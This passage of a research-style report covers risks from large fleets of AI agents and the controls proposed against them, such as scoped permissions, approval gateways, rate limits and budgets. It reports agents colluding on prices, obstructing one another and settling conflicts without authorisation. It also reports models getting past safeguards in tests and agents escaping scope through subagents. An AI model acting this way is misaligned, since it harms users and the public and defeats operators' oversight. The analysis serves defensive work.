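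Similar behaviour can be useful when the agents are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. As more AI traders joined, prices followed the asset's true value more closely. The researchers then told every trader, in identical commentary, that the reported value was 25% to 30% too high and that they should trade on a lower figure. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. In a separate test of seven models, behaviour was more strongly correlated in more capable pairs, and whether the same company had built both models made no significant difference.

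### What agents did in Anthropic's experiments

The evidence so far mostly concerns agents that answer the same question separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported what happened when groups of Claude agents shared files, markets and servers.

In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and give it any name. Eighteen picked "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents gave their first story the same title. These coincidences are harmless, but agents that choose the same name may also choose the same server to restart first. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found a similar pattern in coordination games, where language models were much better than people at settling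 on the same action but much worse at choosing different ones.

In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They began sending automatic requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Retrying makes sense for a single agent, but it blocks the system when every agent does it. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, and a rate limit might also have helped.

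Agents can also make matching choices that benefit them at other people's expense. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where all paid the same wholesale price and each was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Banning private messages would not have stopped them from coordinating, because even without any direct communication they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

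Groups of agents sometimes fail at problems that one of their members could solve alone. In 400 trials per model, Anthropic gave four agents different sets of facts about a decision, and the facts that all four had favoured the wrong option. Groups running the Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly.

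In the most troubling experiment, three copies of one model had contradictory goals. Each had to rewrite the same program on a shared server in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours. With every model tested, agents assumed that the others were deliberately interfering and obstructed one another. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, most episodes either ended with one agent prevailing by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of those an agent had first forced the others out.

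A truce among agents may not be what their users wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled their conflict without authorisation by holding a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up their instructions. In many other truces, the agents cleaned up and asked a person to decide, which is much closer to what an operator would want.

Anthropic designed these settings to expose problems, so the results don't measure how often such failures occur in real deployments. It deliberately gave the three agents incompatible instructions, although a behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test. Its simulated market had no regulator and no customers who could complain. Anthropic also expects agents in the wider world to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. That expectation applies less to a single operator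 such as the cloud company, whose 2,000 tasks share one model and similar instructions and so are closer to the experiments than to the wider world.

### From a failed run to a catastrophe

When many tasks fail together, the result may be only a nuisance, such as a blocked job queue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates an initial failure from its spread, from people's failure to stop it, and from the loss of any realistic way to recover. Each step needs its own evidence, and proof that agents fail together supports only the early ones.

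For the most serious cases, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a strict definition of loss of control, which requires that AI systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Where recovery is still possible, the paper distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. Accidental loss of control results from the speed of the systems, the links between them, or people's dependence on them. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. An accident should end once someone breaks the links that sustain it, but an adversarial system can adapt to whatever people do.

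It may be hard to tell which type of failure is happening. Anthropic's three agents were each following a user's instructions, but their activity would have looked like an attack to someone watching the server. Gruetzemacher's taxonomy has a category for such behaviour, which resembles hostile action but arises from the complexity of the systems.

#### Many critical systems make the same error

Gruetzemacher uses "cascade event" for a failure that spreads between AI systems faster than people can respond, as in a financial flash crash. For such an event to become catastrophic, agents would need the power to change live systems in services such as electricity, water or payments. Many operators would also have to share a flaw, something would have to trigger it everywhere at about the same time, and the damage would have to last longer than people could keep the services running by hand.

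Some evidence supports the early steps. Landymore, in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, describes a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud division after engineers let an AI tool make changes. Amazon blamed user error and said the disruption affected one service in parts of China. Separate companies can also share dependencies without realising it. Insider.gr's *Έπεσαν ChatGTP, Grok, Claude και Gemini* describes an outage in which the main chatbots failed within the same minute, followed almost immediately by the coding tool Cursor, which relies on some of their models. The cause was unconfirmed but may have been shared cloud or internet infrastructure.

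In that outage, the AI services only stopped. It would be worse if they kept running and all took the same wrong action. There is no known case of that happening across a country's essential services.

#### Shutting down becomes too costly

A company can lose control of an AI system even if the off switch still works. Suppose that after ten years of automated maintenance, nobody at the cloud company remembers how to run the servers. An engineer could halt all 2,000 tasks in a second, but the servers would start to fail within days and no one could repair them. The company would probably leave the system on, even after beginning to distrust it.

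Gruetzemacher calls the society-wide version "slow capture" and expects it to take years. Human skills would have to decline across many critical sectors, and institutions would have to lose the ability to change course. Mitchell and her co-authors describe a similar loss of skills among people who supervise automation. Carlucci and colleagues identify another mechanism, in which agents write code and tests that later agents use as a guide, so the standard for normal behaviour gradually comes to reflect the agents' own judgement. An outsider who took over would have few independent records of how the system was meant to work.

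Heavy use of AI is weak evidence for slow capture, because people can rely on a service and still be able to replace it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation becomes a permanent loss of human power only if people also lose every realistic way to regain it. A company could test whether it can still manage without agents by running some servers without them for a week.

#### A system resists control

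A system that resisted control would have to pursue something its operators didn't want, and have enough skill and access to continue after they objected. It would also have to avoid detection, or at least act faster than people could respond. According to Carlucci and colleagues, even a working stop command may arrive too late, either because the warning sits in a queue or because the company's own procedures delay the decision.

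The recent incidents involve actual models, unlike the other accounts of resistance. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of models taking problematic steps, including attempts to get past safeguards. OpenAI considered the Hugging Face break-in the most severe it had seen. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by two leading models in one set of tests.

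The totals are less alarming than they look, because developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and even a small rate produces many episodes. Some of the tests were attempts to provoke misbehaviour, and most episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that experts attribute the incidents it covers to preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Researchers had relaxed the models' safeguards, and the models were trying to complete the tests they were given.

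That explanation makes a hostile motive less likely, but an agent can do serious damage while trying to finish an assigned task. The explanation also leaves open whether models would keep resisting after people had noticed and objected, which is necessary for adversarial loss of control. If they would, using the same model for every copy would make matters worse, because a tendency in one copy is probably present in all 2,000. But it would also help the operator, who could test a few copies to find a tendency in the rest.

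#### One person directs many agents to do harm

Misuse falls outside Gruetzemacher's definition because someone is in control. A criminal's system could meet most of the conditions for good governance, with agents that stay within their limits, report everything and stop on command. So better control by operators doesn't protect the public from an operator who wants to cause harm.

In the past, a person who planned something harmful on a large scale usually needed helpers, and any of them might refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. Agents could remove that obstacle. A model may refuse harmful requests, but if one copy accepts a request, thousands of others probably will too.

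This would become catastrophic only if the person had access to capable models that accepted the work, and if the agents could replace the skills and equipment that helpers once supplied. Many targets would also have to be vulnerable, and defenders would have to be unable to repair them in time. Cyberattacks come closest to meeting these conditions because software can do most of the work. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

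The warning is a forecast and is not specifically about one person with many agents. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the companies expect more numerous and complicated attacks, but say AI is already helping defenders fix weaknesses that have built up for years. Defenders can also run thousands of agents, but a hospital may take longer to install a patch than an attacker takes to find the flaw.

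### Will most of the harm be ordinary?

In TechRadar's *Forget the AI apocalypse, businesses face a real risk in agent sprawl*, an executive at the software company Kantata argues that talk of an apocalypse distracts from security lapses, data leaks and waste. Companies lose track of which agents exist and what they can access. Old agents still have working passwords, and several teams pay to build the same thing. The article cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that an average Fortune 500 company could have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025.

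The known incidents fit this view. PocketOS lost a database and Amazon had an outage, but neither came close to a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher has a separate category for cases where oversight is degraded but people still have a straightforward way to regain control, and these incidents seem to belong there. The sceptic is almost certainly right that most failures will be like this.

Even if most failures are small, most of the harm may come from a few very large ones, and a short record may contain none of these. In the example with the fully shared flaw, the company sees no sign of trouble in 999 runs out of 1,000. We would therefore expect about the same history of minor outages whether or not a catastrophe is possible.

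Anyone could use this reply to defend a fear of almost any disaster that hasn't happened, so it needs evidence about the steps that would lead to one. Researchers have measured correlated errors, and companies already let agents change live systems. There is much less evidence that a failure could spread through many essential services and defeat attempts at recovery. Such a failure is worth preparing for, but nobody can reliably estimate its probability.

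The sceptic and the pessimist would agree on much of that preparation, because forgotten passwords and excessive permissions make both minor and major failures more likely. They would disagree about spending money on rare events. Suppose each failed task costs the cloud company $1,000. Its average loss is $2,000 per run whether the tasks fail separately or together, but when they fail together it loses $2 million in one day. A company that had budgeted only for the average might not survive that loss.

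## Limits on what each task may touch

The cloud company would lose less on such a day if each task had less access. A task that can reach only one server can damage only that server, whatever causes the failure, so limits on access help even against failures that nobody predicted. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly with agencies from four other countries, lists privilege risks (those that come from an agent's access) first among the risks from agents.

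### Scope, capability and instruction

The scope of a task that clears a full disk might let it read how full the disk is on one server and delete files from the temporary folder there. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, writes a scope as four lists:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R contains the permitted resources, A contains the permitted types of action, and D contains the permitted classes of data. X contains combinations of actions that are forbidden even though each action is permitted alone. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential documents or to send email outside the company, but not both in the same session.

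The model behind the disk task is capable of wiping the whole server, but its instructions are to delete only temporary files. If the instructions are the only safeguard, a single misreading could lead the model to wipe the server. With a scope, software outside the model blocks the command to wipe it.

Developers often rely on instructions to limit what an agent may touch. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM, who typically wrote rules into the agent's prompt. Eight raised the risk that agents would break such rules. One complained that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". Muruaga likewise points out that a model can ignore the instruction "always ask before deleting".

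### Least privilege

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access it needs, for only as long as it needs it. For example, a company might give a disk task a credential that works on only one server and expires when the task ends.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes how to enforce such limits on agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. Every limit is designed to hold whatever the model does, even if an attacker already controls the agent. The agent has no direct connection to the servers and is never given a password. It sends each request to a gateway, a separate program that checks who is asking, which tool they want to use and with what settings. Other programs hold the passwords and carry out the requests that pass.

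The same tool can be safe or harmful depending on its settings. Changing the number of running copies of the payment program from four to six is routine, but changing it to zero takes the payment page offline. A scope therefore has to be more detailed than a list of tools. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) gives a simple version that lists the file paths, commands and internet domains an agent may use.

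A limit can also be dropped between the person who sets it and the software that enforces it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, imagine a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system turns this permission into a credential for sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly, but the credential allows the agent to send any message to anyone.

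Zhou and Zhang also argue that least privilege starts with the choice of plan. An agent looking for outdated programs could log in to every server as an administrator or read the company's inventory. An engineer who saw only the first plan might conclude that the task needs administrator rights everywhere. The agent should first look for a plan that works with the access it already has, and ask for more only if there isn't one.

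### Four kinds of action in three environments

Podala Narasimha sorts actions into four kinds and pairs each kind with three environments: development, where engineers try out changes; staging, where they rehearse them; and production, where they serve customers.

| | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
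| Act | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to people | Needs approval |
| Destroy | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

Observing means reading data such as logs and measurements. Proposing means drafting a change or doing a trial run, so an agent can make many proposals without affecting anything live. Acting means changing a running system, and destroying means deleting part of it. An agent can only propose deletions in production and must leave the rest to people.

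Suppose the company's payment page starts to fail. An agent reads the logs, concludes that the payment program needs a restart, and requests one. Because the restart is an action in production, the gateway suspends the request and shows the engineer on duty the requester, the reason, the exact settings and a preview of the change. If the engineer approves, the gateway passes the request to Kubernetes, which checks it again. This second check blocks deletions and reductions to zero even if an error in the gateway's rules lets them through.

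The engineer's approval covers only that one request. The gateway ties it to a hash, a short code computed from the tool and its settings. Changing the tool or any setting changes the hash, so an approval to restart the payment program doesn't match a request to restart the database. The approval also expires, because a restart that makes sense at two o'clock might interrupt a repair at six. In Muruaga's design, each approval works only once.

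Muruaga uses a score to decide which actions need approval:

Impact = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × reach + w₃ × data sensitivity

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the company chooses the weights (the three w's) and the score above which a person must approve.

Exact approvals could easily overwhelm the people who give them. If 1% of the company's 60,000 actions an hour were changes in production, its reviewers would again face 600 requests an hour and might stop reading them carefully. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations into one clearly limited request. An engineer could approve the same update for 100 named servers at once, with a hash that covers the whole list.

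Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, but Muruaga tested a comparable design by inserting harmful actions directly into agents' work, as if an attacker controlled the model. The limits reduced the success rate of attempts to send data out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of work, to zero, and that of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%. Most of the harmful actions that still got through were of a type the task legitimately needed, such as creating a calendar event. Podala Narasimha acknowledges a similar limitation, that rules can block actions known to be bad but can't prevent an unwise restart when restarts are permitted.

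### When permitted actions add up to an outage

Suppose each of the company's 2,000 tasks may restart one server, which is a narrow scope and a routine action. If a false alarm leads all 2,000 tasks to restart their servers in the same minute, customers lose service. A gateway that checked each request separately would approve every one. Giving each task its own budget wouldn't prevent the outage either, because no task restarts more than one server.

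In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates the purchase to two others, each of which may buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. The remedy is a shared record of the total. An agent has to reserve the item before buying it, and the software checks the record and makes the reservation in a single step so that two agents can't both claim the last one.

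The cloud company could use a shared record to ensure that no more than 20 servers are out of service at once. A task would reserve a place before restarting its server and release it once the server was running again. If each restart took three minutes, restarting all 2,000 servers would take five hours, with at least 99% of them working throughout. A task that got no response from its server would have to keep its place, because the server might still be down. Zhou and Zhang treat a purchase with an unknown outcome the same way.

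A limit like this applies to an outcome, whichever tasks produce it. *AuthorityLens* (2026) also measures authority by outcome. It lists important outcomes and works out which groups of agents could cause each one. For example, if three tasks each manage one of a database's three copies, they can destroy all the copies only by acting together.

Different actions can also add up to something forbidden. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) warns that an agent could spread a forbidden goal over permitted actions by several subagents, and that a check with no memory of earlier actions would allow them all. Muruaga addresses this with a list of forbidden combinations and checks each request against the session's history, but this doesn't catch a combination split between sessions. A company with 2,000 sessions would need a history covering all of them. It would also need a complete list of combinations.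 When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, the success rate of data theft in one benchmark rose from zero to 39.9%.

All 2,000 tasks depend on a shared record. If it breaks, the safe response is to refuse every restart, which halts maintenance until someone repairs it. That risk is probably worth accepting for the few totals that would be disastrous, such as the number of servers out of service or backups deleted, though nobody can list every harmful total in advance.

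#### Compartments

Dividing the system into compartments can limit the damage if nobody thought to list a particular total. The company might split its 2,000 servers into 20 groups of 100 and give the tasks in each group credentials that work only there. A misused credential would then expose only 100 servers. Podala Narasimha uses the divisions built into Kubernetes for this purpose and never gives an agent permission to make changes across all of them.

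Compartments can divide work by type as well as by machine. In Podala Narasimha's architecture, one agent reads logs and other text that an outsider might have tampered with, and a second agent plans changes without seeing the raw text. PocketOS would probably have kept its backups if the agent that could delete its database had not had access to them.

A flaw shared by all 2,000 tasks could still affect all 20 groups of servers at once. Dividing the servers into groups helps against such a flaw only if the company also staggers the work, for example by finishing an update in one group and checking the result before starting the next. The groups also need to be truly separate. If one administrator account opens all 20, an agent that obtains it can reach all 2,000 servers.

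#### What a subagent inherits

An orchestrator with a narrow scope could escape it by starting a subagent with a wider one. To prevent this, a subagent may never hold more authority than the agent that started it. Muruaga's design calculates a subagent's scope from its parent's scope (S₁) and the scope that suits its role (S₂):

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The subagent gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both the orchestrator's scope and the role's scope, and every prohibition in either. For example, if the orchestrator may read and restart servers 1 to 100, and the role allows reading and deleting on servers 50 to 150, the subagent may only read servers 50 to 100. Software outside the model does this calculation at every handover, so the scope can shrink but never grow.

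Muruaga proves that a subagent can never reach more resources than the agent that delegated to it. The proof doesn't cover subagents working in parallel, each of which could use the full allowance. An operator therefore needs a limit on their combined use as well as the limits each one inherits.

An agent might also ask a second agent to do something the first isn't allowed to do. Security engineers call the second agent a "confused deputy" if it has permission and takes the request as legitimate. Reid and colleagues note that AI agents are particularly prone to this because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. They recommend checking authority again at each privileged action. Podala Narasimha also lets an agent do only what both it and the person it works for are allowed to do, so an engineer who can't delete the customer database can't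 get an agent to delete it either.

### Scales of autonomy

Several researchers have published numbered scales of how independently an agent works, but not all of these scales assign permissions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who mostly watches. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one on which autonomy rises with general capability. That scale is of little use for deciding what a capable agent should be allowed to do.

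Two scales from 2026 do assign permissions. One comes from Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, who work at the oil company ExxonMobil. The other appears in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). They use the same labels for different things:

| Level | Zheng and colleagues | *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* |
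|---|---|---|
| A0 | (none) | Observe only |
| A1 | Do a single task when a person calls on the agent | Analyse and propose |
| A2 | Advise, while people take every action | Act after approval |
| A3 | Act under supervision, with approval or a way to reverse or limit the harm | Act alone within set limits |
| A4 | Pursue a goal alone within set limits | Also delegate limited authority to other agents |
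| A5 | Run operations under policies that people set in advance | (none) |

A supplier who promised an "A3" agent could thus mean one that works under supervision or one that works alone.

Zheng and colleagues rate capability on a separate scale, C1 to C5, and describe two systems that ExxonMobil holds one level below what they could do. One repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this alone, but a person supervises it because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers run oil fields and may only advise, partly because physical actions there are largely irreversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorises it.

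Rating each agent separately can be misleading for a large system. In the drilling-data system, each subagent rates C3 by itself, but the whole system rates C4 because it can plan and combine their work. Permissions also need to be rated for the whole system. Neither scale distinguishes a system in which one task may act alone from one in which 2,000 tasks may.

### What narrow scope costs

Lee and colleagues asked each of the 35 IBM developers how their team had dealt with one risk. Eight limited the agent's tools or surroundings, and some of them also made its actions reversible. Nine controlled which data and tools the agent could access, seven added human approval, and five gave the agent narrower goals. Fifteen made the agent more predictable by fixing some of its steps or responses in advance. The counts probably understate what these teams do, since each developer discussed only one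 risk. But the study recruited people who had already dealt with such risks, so other teams may do less.

Twelve of the developers saw a trade-off between safeguards and performance. One said "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". People use agents largely because agents can choose their own steps toward a goal. If the developer specifies every step, an ordinary program could do the job more cheaply. One developer had already turned an agent into a "predefined workflow".

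In Muruaga's tests, the limits reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve requests, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. With approvals available, the completion rate did not fall on travel tasks, but it fell by 13 points on tasks in a workplace messaging service. An operator could reasonably accept such losses where a mistake might delete live data, and reject them for an agent that summarises public web pages. But these were benchmark tasks with definite goals, and the losses might be larger on open-ended work.

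Stopping an agent when it reaches the limit of its scope can also harm the person it works for. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, imagine an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the task, and the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated or decided to hand over the documents. Stopping a task midway could likewise leave a server half-updated, so a task that reaches its limit should escalate, and its scope should include a safe way to back out.

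A task's scope is harder to write when nobody knows what the work will involve. IMDA, the Singapore regulator, advises companies to limit agents' access to tools and outside systems at the planning stage. That works for clearing a disk, but an agent that has to find out why the payment page is slow may need to inspect almost any system.

Zhou and Zhang suggest granting authority in stages. The agent first gets limited access to investigate, then requests permission for the specific change its findings support. The first stage carries some risk because logs can contain private data, but an agent that can only read is much less likely to cause an outage.

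*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a fixed ceiling on an agent's access. Access can rise and fall below the ceiling as the work develops, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. An agent can't earn a higher ceiling through an excellent record, because its own behaviour helps to produce that record. The approach suits open-ended work because the engineer doesn't have to predict the steps. For the slow payment page, the ceiling might allow the agent to read anything except customer records, change anything in staging, and restart one server in production. The agent could then test dozens of explanations without asking for more access.

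## Limits on how many tasks run, how fast and at what cost

An agent that stays within its scope can still do too much. The agent looking into the slow payment page might start 20 subagents to test 20 explanations, and each subagent might start 20 more. They would all inherit the first agent's narrow access, but together they could spend the month's computing budget overnight or restart the same staging server every few seconds.

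Operators can limit the amount of activity in four ways:

- A concurrency cap limits how many tasks or agents run at the same moment.
- A rate limit restricts how many actions happen in a given time, such as deletions per minute.
- A budget restricts the total that a job may use.
- A depth limit restricts how many layers of subagents can exist below the first agent.

Each of these limits misses failures that another would catch. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a system of four agents that an engineering team deployed in late 2025. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until the team received a bill for $47,000. A concurrency cap would not have stopped the loop, because it needed only two agents. A $1,000 budget would have ended it in about six hours, given its average cost of over $4,000 a day.

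A budget does little about 2,000 tasks that restart their servers in the same minute, because restarts cost almost nothing. A rate limit does more, because it puts a ceiling on what can happen before anyone reacts:

Most harmful actions before a stop = rate limit × response time

The cloud company's tasks take 1,000 actions a minute, of which perhaps ten could do serious harm. Suppose the gateway allows at most 20 of these potentially harmful actions a minute. On an ordinary day nobody would notice the limit. If a shared fault made every task do something harmful, and the engineer still took ten minutes to react, 200 harmful actions would get through instead of 10,000.

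A rate limit only helps with bursts of activity. A task that deletes the wrong backup once an hour would never reach the limit, and a real emergency might need 500 restarts at once, so someone has to be able to raise the limit quickly. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* therefore lists rate limits for agents alongside timeouts, built-in delays and a rule that each AI engine runs one agent job at a time. GitHub also prevents its own automation account from triggering further workflows. Otherwise, an agent that reported a problem could trigger a second agent that reported another, and so on indefinitely.

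### How one request can start thousands of agents

Suppose each agent may start *b* subagents, and there may be *d* layers of them below the first agent. The most subagents that one request can start is:

b + b² + … + bᵈ

If each agent can start 20 subagents, three layers allow 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 subagents in total. One layer would allow 20, two would allow 420, and five would allow about 3.4 million. The depth limit therefore affects the total much more than it appears to. Raising the number of subagents per agent from 20 to 25 roughly doubles the three-layer total, but adding a fourth layer multiplies it by about 20.

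If an engineer tells an orchestrator to split up a job, it may tell its subagents to do the same, so thousands of agents can start without anyone asking for that many. OpenAI's Codex documentation page *Subagents* warns that a higher depth limit can turn broad instructions into "repeated fan-out". Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, cites a public bug report in which Codex logged 632 concurrent session loops within one second. The user's weekly allowance ran out 20 to 50 times faster than it would have with a single agent.

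A cap on the total number of subagents would prevent this at any depth. A cap on how many run at once would only spread the 8,420 agents over a longer time.

### What real products limit

By default, Claude Code limits subagents to 20 running at once and three layers of nesting, though one mode doesn't enforce the limit of 20 (Soldani, 2026, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*). Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* confirms this and states that there is no limit on the total number of subagents in a session. Kno2gether, a third-party guide, reports that the nesting limit was five layers when Anthropic introduced nested subagents in June 2026.

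Other products have different defaults. OpenClaw is an open-source agent, and its figures come from OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

| | Subagents running at once | Layers | What the cap covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20 | 3 | The whole session |
| Codex | 6 | 1 | The whole session |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 | Each agent |

OpenClaw's cap may be the loosest, although it looks the strictest, because it applies to each agent separately. If each agent started five subagents, over five layers, 3,905 subagents could in principle run at once unless another limit intervened. OpenAI's later sample configuration for Codex, *示例配置*, still shows six as an example but leaves the default to the software.

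Claude Code's cap doesn't apply in ultracode mode, and users who turn that mode on accept that Claude may start large jobs. In any mode, a finished subagent can be resumed without a check against the cap, so the number running can pass 20. Users can also change the cap to any positive whole number. According to Soldani, managed policy, which an organisation imposes on its staff's installations, is the only one of Claude Code's main controls that a user can't switch off. A company that wants a firm cap would presumably have to set it there.

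Claude Code also has "workflows", scripts that run many subagents, and these have separate limits. Anthropic limits each run to 1,000 agents in total and, by default, 16 at once, which users can raise to 256. A run that schedules more than 25 agents, or that looks likely to use more than 1.5 million tokens, triggers a "Large workflow" warning. The warning doesn't pause the run, and people using ultracode, who are the most likely to start very large jobs, never see it. They are also exempt from the cap on ordinary subagents.

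Anthropic says the limit of 16 protects the user's computer from overload and the total of 1,000 stops runaway loops. Nothing suggests that anyone chose these limits to match how many agents one person can oversee, and 20 agents is already more than the eight to twelve robots that one operator could handle in most experiments. Infrastructure companies allow far more. Cloudflare, which developers pay to host their agents, lists the maximum for one account as "tens of millions+".

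The makers tend to switch concurrency caps on by default and leave budgets optional. Anthropic lets developers building agents with its software cap the number of turns or the dollars spent, and recommends a budget for agents in production. With neither limit set, an agent runs until it ends the task on its own. OpenAI's sample configuration lists a shared token budget as "under development and off by default". OpenClaw's design record for its swarm feature rules out a mandatory budget. These defaults would not have stopped the two agents that ran up the $47,000 bill.

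### Dividing a budget among subagents

Ye and Tan propose giving every agent a "contract" that lists its task, tools, resources, deadline and test of success. When several agents share a job, their combined use of each resource must stay within the budget for the whole job:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

Here each *c* is the amount one agent consumes, and B is the total. The rule applies separately to tokens, money, searches and anything else the operator counts.

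Suppose the cloud company's engineer gives an orchestrator $500 to update the servers. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10% to 15% in reserve for coordination and surprises, so the orchestrator sets aside $50 and gives 100 subagents $4.50 each. A subagent must pay for any help out of its own $4.50. One that finishes after spending $3 returns the other $1.50 to a common pool. If the job grew to 8,420 subagents, they would have less than six cents each, and the company would still spend no more than $500.

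In one experiment, Ye and Tan had one agent write code for 70 programming problems and a second agent review it. They ran each problem once with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of review, and once with no token budget and up to six rounds. The tighter limits cut average use by 90%, from about 34,600 tokens to 3,500. The agents solved 52.9% of the problems with the tighter limits and 60.0% with the looser ones. That difference isn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

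The token budget probably accounts for little of the reduction in token use. Agents with limits used about 7% of their allowance on average, so few can have come close to running out. They also had fewer rounds and received running reports of how much they had used, which may have mattered more. Without limits, the standard deviation of token use was about twice the average, so a few runaway runs probably account for much of the reduction. A budget is still useful, because an operator mostly needs protection from the rare run that never ends.

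Tight limits can also make agents perform worse. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while agents with 90 seconds and a moderate amount of reasoning solved 86%.

#### How a divided budget can leak

An agent can exceed its token budget before the software stops it. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, three agents researched 50 topics, and their allocations never added up to more than the total. But one agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 tokens before the software halted it. The software counts a response's tokens only after the model has finished it, so it can block the next response but can't cut short the current one. Each agent can therefore overrun by one response. That hardly matters with two agents, but 2,000 agents that reached their limits together could overrun by 2,000 responses, so even a good budget works better with a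 cap on how many agents run at once.

Subagents can also spend the same money twice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, 11 of which involved a race between agents that shared a budget. If 20 subagents check the balance at the same moment and each spends the last $10, they spend $200. When Khan reproduced this pattern, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. A counter that checked the balance and deducted the money in a single step, like the shared record of purchases, prevented the overspending in all 30.

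Programmers can forget to use such a counter. Khan's alternative uses Rust, a programming language that can prevent a program from copying a value. If the budget is such a value, a program that gives the same budget to two subagents won't compile, so the programmer finds the mistake before any agent runs.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that divides budgets while the agents run. It subtracts a subagent's allowance from its parent's, and a parent with a limit on some resource can't start a subagent without a limit on the same resource. It also caps each response at the number of tokens left, which reduces the overrun that Ye and Tan saw.

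Version 0.0.3 of Concordat accepted negative amounts, which reversed the rule. A parent with 100 tool calls that gave a subagent −50 would end up with 150. This version also ignored a dollar budget that had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both problems in version 0.0.4. The library's published tests concern a different rule, that an airline's agent must get a customer's "yes" before changing a booking, so they don't show how well its budgets work.

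Even a budget that is never exceeded limits spending more reliably than harm. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, and six cents might have been enough to do it. For dangerous actions, the company needs a limit on the number of actions, such as ten deletions per job. It can enforce this limit exactly because the gateway can count each deletion before carrying it out. Some of the reserve should also pay for backing out of a job safely when the money runs out.

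### Limits in securities trading and aviation

Regulators already limit automated activity in other fields. Stock trading is the closest comparison, because a faulty trading program can do great damage in minutes.

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital put new software into use, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders without recognizing that earlier ones had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent more than 4 million orders to the market in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second, and lost over $460 million.

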